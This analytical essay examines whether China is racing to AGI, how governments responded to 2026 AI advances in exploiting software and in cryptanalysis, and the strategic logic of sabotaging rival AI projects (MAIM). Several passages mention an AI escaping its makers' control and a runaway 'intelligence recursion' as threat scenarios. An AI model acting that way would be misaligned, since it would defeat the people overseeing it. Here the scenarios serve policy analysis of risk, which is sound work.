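| Use of AI throughout the economy | "Fully implement" AI Plus |
| Chips and other key technologies | Take "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" |
| Very large computing clusters | Conduct feasibility studies |
| General AI | Explore "pathways" towards it |

Translators disagree about the last of these goals. The Chinese term can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, and Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, reads it in the second sense. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that the same passage uses a different term for general-purpose models. That makes AGI the more likely meaning. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, leaves AGI out, so the goal is apparently not urgent.

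The five-year plan contains one bolder promise, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It appears in a list of brain science projects, next to treatments for brain disease, and has no budget or date. It looks more like a research programme than the start of a national race.

### Money for chips

Beijing uses its strongest language about chips and spends much of its money on them. The state's third chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion, more than the $39 billion that the American CHIPS Act set aside for factories. Charles Sun of Yale told DigiChina's forum that China's finance ministry had proposed giving Chinese products a 20 per cent price advantage when government buyers compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half the usual price for power. According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about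 AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a journal of the Communist Party's training school cited the CHIPS Act as an example of the "unconventional measures" that other countries take.

China would need chips whether it wanted to build AGI or put AI in every factory, so this spending alone doesn't show which it has in mind. The timing is more informative. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where engineers put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the best. Chinese contacts thought the country was roughly five years from having its own usable machines for printing the most advanced circuits. If they are right, the machines would arrive around 2031, too late to help in a race that ended in 2028.

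Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm, thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip development, which is now an engineering problem. The five-year plan therefore aims to get more use out of the chips China already has by linking data centres into a national network and moving companies onto shared cloud services.

### Is the race an American story?

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is close and think present methods probably won't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national goal, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the race is between American companies, which use the threat of China to argue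 for cheap energy and against regulation.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives an early example. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a "dangerous fiction" because China might respond to the fiction by starting a real race.

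Companies can profit from true claims, so the lobbying proves little about China. Spending and priorities are better evidence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts four American companies' announced AI spending for 2026 at $650 billion. Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that talk most about AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its public share sale. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which spread from country to country.

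Qian makes the best reply. She accepts that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything. But she thinks official wording is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories are doing. Several have named AGI as their goal, and others are working on the same feedback loop as American companies without calling it that. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai said that a system that learns from its own agents' work had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the research as a contribution to AI Plus.

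A company that automates programming to save money may therefore end up with much the same technology as one that does it to reach AGI. Analysts who search Chinese documents for American terms would miss both.

Qian also describes a different theory, held by many prominent Chinese scientists, that an AI needs a body to reach AGI and must learn by acting in the physical world and seeing what happens. Robots learn more slowly than software can rewrite itself, so people who hold this theory expect no sudden takeoff. This theory has reached the top of the government. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds it, briefed Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025.

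These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mainly describe the government, while Qian mainly describes the laboratories. The government would decide whether to attack a rival, and nobody in this dispute has shown that it expects AI competition to be winner-take-all. But Chinese laboratories could produce very capable AI sooner than official plans suggest.

### Too few chips, or too little interest?

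A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips might also talk about efficiency, robots and adoption. Qian suspects the shortage has even influenced what Chinese researchers believe, since people with little computing power are drawn to theories in which it isn't decisive. Low spending on frontier models is therefore weak evidence that Beijing isn't interested in AGI.

How China distributes its chips is better evidence. Suppose the United States has ten times as many chips as China, and each country divides its chips equally among five laboratories. Each Chinese laboratory then has a tenth as many chips as an American one. If China instead gives all its chips to one laboratory, that laboratory has half as many as each American one. So a government that is racing has more reason to concentrate its chips when they are scarce. Transformer found no concerted move in China to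 do this, and the five-year plan instead aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies.

Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. If China's leaders had expected the contest to end within two years, they would probably have accepted every chip on offer and dealt with Huawei's sales later. They seem to have cared more about building a Chinese chip industry, which makes sense in a long competition. This is the strongest evidence that Beijing did not expect a short race, but its policy could have other explanations. Chinese regulators said they feared that Nvidia's chips could be tracked or disabled through hidden features. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, and Graylin reports that they still trained their best models largely on rented chips.

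### The fast-follower strategy

A fast follower lets somebody else pay to find out what works, reproduces it within months, and then competes on price or on how well it uses the result. DeepSeek did roughly this when it matched OpenAI's reasoning model in early 2025.

China's leaders seem comfortable with this approach. The *China Bulletin* (2026) from the USCC, the congressional commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project, notes that Beijing presses its laboratories to use Chinese chips. It has not pressed them as hard about how they train their models, although Washington accuses several of large-scale distillation. Beijing is apparently more worried about depending on American chips than on American ideas.

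Open-weight releases also fit this strategy, so they are weaker evidence of what Beijing expects. A state that believed a lead would be decisive would not give away a model that put it ahead, but a follower loses little by releasing one that its rival has already surpassed, and may win some of the rival's customers. Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and openness seemed to be mainly a business decision.

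A state that expects to copy the leader within a year has little reason to attack, because in the earlier model such a short lead would not justify a war.

An attack on the leader's laboratories would also end research that benefits the follower for as long as it can copy the results. Suppose the leader spends 10 units to develop each generation of models and the follower spends 3 to reproduce it. If the follower destroyed the laboratories, it would have to spend the 10 itself or go without the next generation.

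China could come to have less to gain from leaving American laboratories alone. An American company might keep its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, to which China had no access, or progress might become so fast that a six-month-old copy was far weaker than the original. Effective American measures against distillation and theft would have the same result, much as Katzke and Futerman argue about security.

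### Did Beijing's views change during 2026?

Chinese interest in advanced AI grew. In January the heads or leading researchers of four of the country's main AI developers spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The March plan brought AGI into a major national policy document. In July Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026).

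Xi's speech there, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), was about openness and risk. The State Council (2026) reports that he called for AI to be "always under human control" and for countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far. The second request was presumably aimed at American chip controls. Loke takes Xi's emphasis on openness as an implicit rejection of the view that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Xi spoke of human control again in Washington in September.

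Two of the experts who returned from Shanghai disagree about how much Chinese thinking on safety has changed. Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and sees a growing network of institutes that test advanced models. Graylin found that regulators still care most about controlling information, and that laboratories give almost no priority to the danger of losing control of AI. Both may be right if the change has begun with Xi and the institutes but has not yet reached the companies.

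Secrecy would be a more worrying sign than alarm about safety. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with companies about limiting foreign access to the best ones, including some not yet released. DeepSeek is also now partly state-owned.

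Travel advice and a stake in a successful company are ordinary ways to protect a valuable industry. Controls on models would be stronger evidence of Beijing's expectations, because they would contradict Xi's talk of openness and suggest that Beijing thought it had something worth keeping to itself. Even then, Beijing might only want a bargaining chip like the one it has in rare earths. The laboratories reported no pressure to close their models. Graylin thinks they may not have known of the plan for controls, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than the reports implied.

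None of this amounts to a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still concluded in October, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They expect leaders with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. METR's public finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace falls well short of showing rapid self-improvement, but evidence of this kind could change minds in Beijing.

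### How far official speech can be trusted

Xi's phrase about human control is hard to interpret. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but can mean very different things, including cybersecurity and political control. The phrase may make an American reader think of an AI that escapes from its makers and a Chinese regulator think of a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party.

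Xi also had an audience to win over. On the eve of the conference, 29 countries had signed up to a new Chinese-led organization for cooperation on AI, and many of them want cheap access to the technology. A speech about beating the Americans to superintelligence would have served him badly with that audience, even if he expected to do so.

The five-year plan is better evidence than a speech because officials have to act on it. Graylin reports that Beijing judges regional leaders by jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, and that these leaders choose their AI projects accordingly. So thousands of officials are working towards adoption, whatever Xi privately thinks of AGI. Adoption includes the armed forces. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI and unmanned weapons play a large part. China could therefore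 become much more dangerous to its neighbours without racing to AGI.

A published plan would also leave out a secret programme. In 1946 Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, and nine years later his government decided to build one. Chinese leaders could likewise dismiss AGI in public while preparing to pursue it. But a secret project would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and Chinese AI companies would probably notice that the chips were going elsewhere.

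## How did governments respond to the AI advances of 2026?

Twice in 2026, a few American companies had an AI ability that nobody else was known to have. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Either ability could help a state spy on its rivals or disable their networks, so other governments' responses are some evidence of how they would react to a larger breakthrough.

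### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of major flaws in operating systems and other software. Intruders can exploit such flaws until they are repaired, so Anthropic did not put the model on sale. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. The Business Times reported that banks and governments around the world rushed to check their defences. Epoch AI later judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them.

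Anthropic did not give China access to the model. Someone who had it might find a way into Chinese banks, while the people defending those banks could not use it to look for the same flaws. The Chinese branch of IDC, a market research firm, warned of a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western defences. American fixes to widely used software would also protect Chinese users who installed them, but would not cover software used only in China.

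The Chinese Communist Party's main journal complained in May of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" by the West. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described a government that publicly championed open AI but privately feared a closed American model.

By then the gap was closing. In June Anthropic had put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, so China's exclusion lasted about four months on that test. It lasted longer for harder work. In December Chen Libo, a security engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said Chinese models were still behind at finding bugs in mature, widely used software, according to Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert*.

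A four-month lead is far from permanent, but it gives a spy agency enough time to break into many networks and leave itself a way back in, so the damage could continue after the lead is gone.

Time pressure was the only one of the three signs of a crisis that was clearly present, and it fell mainly on the people repairing software. Chinese commentators feared for banks and data, not for the survival of the state, and neither government publicly threatened force over the model. The two governments did accuse each other of hacking. In August American officials said they had foiled a Chinese operation against the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. Legal Daily reports that Lin Jian, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called this a smear and accused Washington of planting hidden access in the centre that keeps China's official time, in preparation for large-scale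 sabotage.

But China first made that accusation in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the alleged target was not an AI laboratory. The accusation fits the long history of spying between the two countries better than it fits a fear of losing an AI race.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, White House officials said that models like Mythos made a channel of communication with China essential, to avoid conflicts over their use. China had suggested regular talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. But two American officials expected few substantive commitments from the summit, and the governments did not announce a channel until September.

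Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, proposed a hotline on which Washington or Beijing could report a suspected AI incident without taking the blame for it. A criminal with a stolen model, or an AI that had escaped its makers' control, might cause damage that looked like a government's attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation against the wrong country. Ng also explained that a wider agreement was difficult because Washington sees AI as a danger to contain, while Beijing sees containment as an attack on a technology that every economy needs.

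In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He said this would require cooperation with China, but he wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Beijing's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Russian outlet The Insider reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry between great powers.

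A state that feared being shut out forever should welcome a pause by the leader. But Amodei's version would have left China short of chips during the pause, so Beijing could have rejected it regardless of what it expected from AI.

Xi came to Washington later that month. The White House announced in a fact sheet a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's name uses Trump's term for AI, which both leaders had agreed to adopt. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

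Nobody defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a limit in advance by saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

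The channel was still not working in mid-November, when VOA reported that contact depended mostly on senior officials getting in touch directly. Bessent expected negotiators at Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November, to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. Afterwards he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, neither side put this agreement in a written statement.

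| What they agreed | Where it is recorded | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Next exchange due by November |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet; both governments announced it | Not operating in mid-November |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments announced it | A promise of further work |
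| People involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks | Nothing in writing |

The understanding on military decisions is the most ambitious of these and has the weakest basis. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The two countries' narrower promise in 2024, that people and not AI would control the use of nuclear weapons, at least concerns a single, recognizable decision.

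A working channel would not be enough either, because somebody has to answer it. The American and Chinese militaries already have a hotline, but American officials have complained that China often does not pick up. Senior officials who know each other can settle a dispute that lasts for weeks, but a cyberattack might spread across a country's banks before they could talk.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Washington and Beijing began work on one for AI without a comparable emergency. That suggests they expect accidents and expect to keep dealing with each other afterward.

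### The weaknesses in encryption

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes more work, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method is fast enough to be useful. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, relies on a different problem of the same kind.

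A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Segal explains in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that experts have generally assumed one might exist in five to ten years. Governments and companies have therefore developed "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics. Replacing the old methods is expensive and often means buying new equipment, and many organizations have put it off.

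On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the advice within hours. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who studies mathematical cryptography, as calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

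Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the findings were unrelated to papers Anthropic had just published on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in some of those standards. They did not disclose which methods were vulnerable, what techniques they had used, or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away.

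VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been privately telling officials since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. American officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

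The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report with unnamed sources, says that Anthropic's research in this field had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering stricter measures that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work, make companies limit how well their commercial models could find cryptographic weaknesses, and give the NSA the first look at any important finding.

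### Can the United States keep the discovery to itself?

These proposals go further towards keeping an AI ability under government control than anything else Washington was known to be considering. They would also let a codebreaking agency learn early which foreign messages it might soon be able to read, and other governments are bound to notice that.

In public, however, the NSA and its partners described "widespread use" of such abilities, including by criminals and adversaries, as inevitable. The two positions are compatible if secrecy is meant to gain time. Chinese models are only months behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves up to about seven months to change their own systems, so a delay of a few months could make a real difference to the two companies. It would help hospitals, power companies and small firms much less, because they will probably take years to change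 theirs. Some of the time has already passed, since the companies made the discoveries before December.

Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The companies' own account supports his prediction, because if two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third with equally good models could probably find them too. Pausing the research also means that defenders learn less about which systems to replace first.

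The announcements gave rivals some help by indicating roughly where to look for breakthroughs. Hu (2026) noticed in *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, an article in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, that American officials had used the plural for both "companies" and "discoveries", and concluded that there were breakthroughs beyond the ones Anthropic had published. Hu also quoted the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

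The best argument for a longer American lead is that finding or using these weaknesses may take enormous numbers of chips, in which case knowing where to look will not be enough to catch up. But Chinese models can already do useful work in a related field. In November, researchers in Finland and China credited them with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). If most of these were programming errors, as such flaws often are, they were easier to find than a weakness in the mathematics itself.

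### Beijing, Moscow and London

Britain responded fastest and openly sided with the United States. Its National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent action on the same day as the NSA. The centre's technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His confirmation is useful because the public could not check the companies' findings, although Britain had been hearing about them from the Americans.

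Chinese state media were calm. Xinhua, the official news agency, reported the companies' statement as plain news. State television told viewers not to panic, according to ITHome's *央视谈 AI 破解“抗量子密码*, but its report covered Anthropic's published work on lattices, not the findings the companies had withheld. A Tsinghua University researcher said in the report that the American post-quantum standards rested on less solid foundations than people had thought. China has been collecting proposals for its own standards since February 2025 and had 119 under public review by September.

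Global Times reported more concern about access than about encryption. Many Chinese companies cannot use the best foreign models, and those that can may have their accounts suspended for asking about security. One participant in the discussion called this a new "chokepoint", the word Chinese officials use for advanced chips. As with chips, the proposed remedy was domestic production, in this case of Chinese models that could find and fix security flaws.

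The Russian government seems to have said nothing in public. Yulia Voronova, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the newspaper Kommersant that she thought a wave of break-ins was possible and that companies would have to replace some cash machines and industrial sensors. She added that security depends on much more than encryption.

The December findings put governments under more time pressure than Mythos had, since the NSA used the word "immediately" and two companies cut years from their plans. But again nobody spoke of force, and no government said its survival was at stake. Governments had a safer answer to the threat than attacking anybody, because the new encryption standards are public. A state that fears American codebreakers can adopt them or design its own, as China is doing.

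Changing encryption does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and American agencies presumably do the same. If the weaknesses prove usable, the state with the largest archive could learn a great deal about its rivals' spies, weapons and negotiations. The loss would be serious but probably not fatal, because armed forces can protect their most important orders with secret keys that they deliver by hand, which do not depend on the mathematics of RSA or elliptic curves.

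### Why public calm is weak evidence

Governments may have taken both advances calmly, but Trump's speeches in the autumn were a very poor guide to Washington's worries. In September, while he was denouncing calls for a slowdown, his officials were already in private talks with the companies about encryption. By October at least one of those companies had stopped a line of research. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it.

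Governments have reasons to sound calm whatever they believe. Alarm can cause panic. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value in the week of the announcements. A government planning sabotage has a stronger reason to sound calm, because a warning would let its rival move equipment, tighten security or strike first.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is secretly preparing to sabotage a rival's AI project. If a government with such a plan would stay calm in public nine times out of ten, and one without a plan would always stay calm, then seeing calm should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent. Calm is even weaker evidence if governments without plans sometimes sound alarmed too, perhaps to win money from a legislature. Months of calm add little, because a government that has decided to hide its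 plan would probably stay quiet the whole time.

Reporters learned of the pauses within weeks or months, partly because the companies involved have thousands of employees and many outside partners. A plan for sabotage would be easier to hide because it would involve far fewer people, all of them used to keeping secrets. Historians needed declassified documents to reconstruct how Kennedy's advisers had discussed attacking China's nuclear sites.

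Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained after the December announcement that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks" and trust that the laboratories were not hiding an attack. Rival governments have the same difficulty with Washington's reassurances. China's leaders have to decide how far to believe the same companies and the NSA, with much less reason to trust them.

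## Would states attack a rival's AI programme, and would it work?

A government would hide any plan to sabotage a rival's AI, but outsiders can still analyse when such an attack would make sense. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead states to use force if it continued, without predicting whether it will. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

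### The conditions for an attack

In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses the attacker would suffer, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The earlier model covers the shift and the losses, and touches on how well an attack would work, but it leaves out inevitability. A government that expects a war anyway is only choosing when to fight it. If its chance of winning is 50 per cent now and will be 45 per cent later, it has a reason to fight now, although such a small decline would not justify starting a war it could avoid.

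The final version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios for preventive military action and keeps the same conclusion. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it.

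War looks unlikely partly because leaders would have to hold all these beliefs at once to choose it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gave each of these a 50% chance would put the chance of all three at one in eight. With the numbers used earlier, that would barely justify a war even if it did no damage.

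Those beliefs could spread quickly, though. Import AI asks whether people who understand AI should explain its importance to policymakers, since doing so might make an attack more likely. In Predd and colleagues' exercises, players with such beliefs wanted a response that would have required the American government to bypass its usual procedures. But keeping officials ignorant is not much safer, because they might then learn about AGI in the middle of a crisis.

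### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Most writing about attacks on AI projects is about a follower trying to stop the leader. The simplified model of the commitment problem gives a possible reason why a leader that already had AGI might be more tempted to attack. Suppose the attacker would lose 0.3 by going to war, any shift in power would be permanent, and the future is again worth nine times as much as the present.

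| Who attacks, and why | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning after the shift | Attack pays if the shift is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower, to prevent a monopoly | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| A leader, to preserve its monopoly | 95% | 50% | 9% |

Both states stand to lose the same amount of power, but the leader attacks with less than half the suspicion its rival would need. The leader expects to win almost everything by fighting, so its rival can offer it very little in return for peace.

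The leader would also be more certain of the danger. Before anyone has AGI, a follower can doubt that AGI is possible or that it would matter much. A state that had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might see a rival only months behind. It could also use its AGI to plan an attack on that rival and limit the damage from retaliation.

These reasons are far from conclusive. A leader can try to stay ahead by improving its own AI, much as the United States built more atomic bombs instead of attacking the Soviet Union. A leader that attacked would have to stop every follower, perhaps more than once. The example also leaves out the risk of nuclear retaliation. No state can attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI until it has one, so for now a follower's attack is the more immediate question.

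### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of opinion about how likely such attacks are, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that powerful states would want to stop a rival's project because the rival might use the resulting superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

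"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. A state that expects this has little reason to begin. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The clearest trigger for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as fully autonomous AI research, unlike the AI-assisted research that companies do today. A rival would respond in steps, starting with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with sabotage would give the other side a chance to back down.

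Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before the rival can use the result. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

MAIM requires rivals to know where each other's largest computing clusters are, whether AI is doing research there, how much of the work people still do, and how close the project is to success. Hendrycks and Khoja propose supplementing spying with inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. They also want states to leave their projects vulnerable enough to be stopped.

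Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM both as a prediction of how states will behave and as a policy that would make the world safer. Most of their critics accept that states will fear a rival's superintelligence but doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

### Where is the red line?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider this one of the main differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence.

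Drawing the line earlier brings other problems, as David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous abilities would rule out a lot of ordinary progress. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training.

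Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably send more of them if it knew that NATO countries would never do so.

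In both examples, everyone would know what had happened, but the automation of research is gradual, and no single event makes it obvious. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and a foreign government would have had to decide at which point to object.

Analysts also disagree about how much time a rival would have. Abecassis warns that a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even a few months might be too short if a government had to find out what was happening, persuade its leaders and escalate from small attacks to larger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could agree on earlier red lines once they had better ways to check on each other. Washington and Beijing are far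 from such an agreement, since their planned channel for AI incidents does not define an incident.

### Can rivals see enough?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide a project by putting a data centre underground or spreading the work over many smaller sites. Even if a rival could see the project, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was.

Hendrycks and Khoja think hiding an AI programme is difficult for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Security at most AI companies is also poor enough for a well-funded spy agency to see what they are doing. This could change quickly if governments came to fear sabotage, because companies would have much more reason to invest in security.

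Abecassis finds the proposal circular. States would threaten sabotage to make their rivals accept inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this by threatening something else the rival values, but the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage might be one. They are right that MAIM does not create the problem. But a government following their advice would still have poor information when deciding whether to attack, and as in Debs and Monteiro's theory, it might hit a state that had no secret project.

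MAIM also gives states a reason to keep their security weak. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into each other's projects and disrupt them by cyberattack. Weak security would also let in criminals and smaller states, and they might want to use the models rather than break them.

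### How long would the damage last?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not to stop them, partly because a developer whose training run is attacked can restart from the last good copy. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both continue more slowly. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game in which the countries that are losing the race regularly turn to open war. The games' outcomes may differ mainly because their designers made different assumptions about how well sabotage works.

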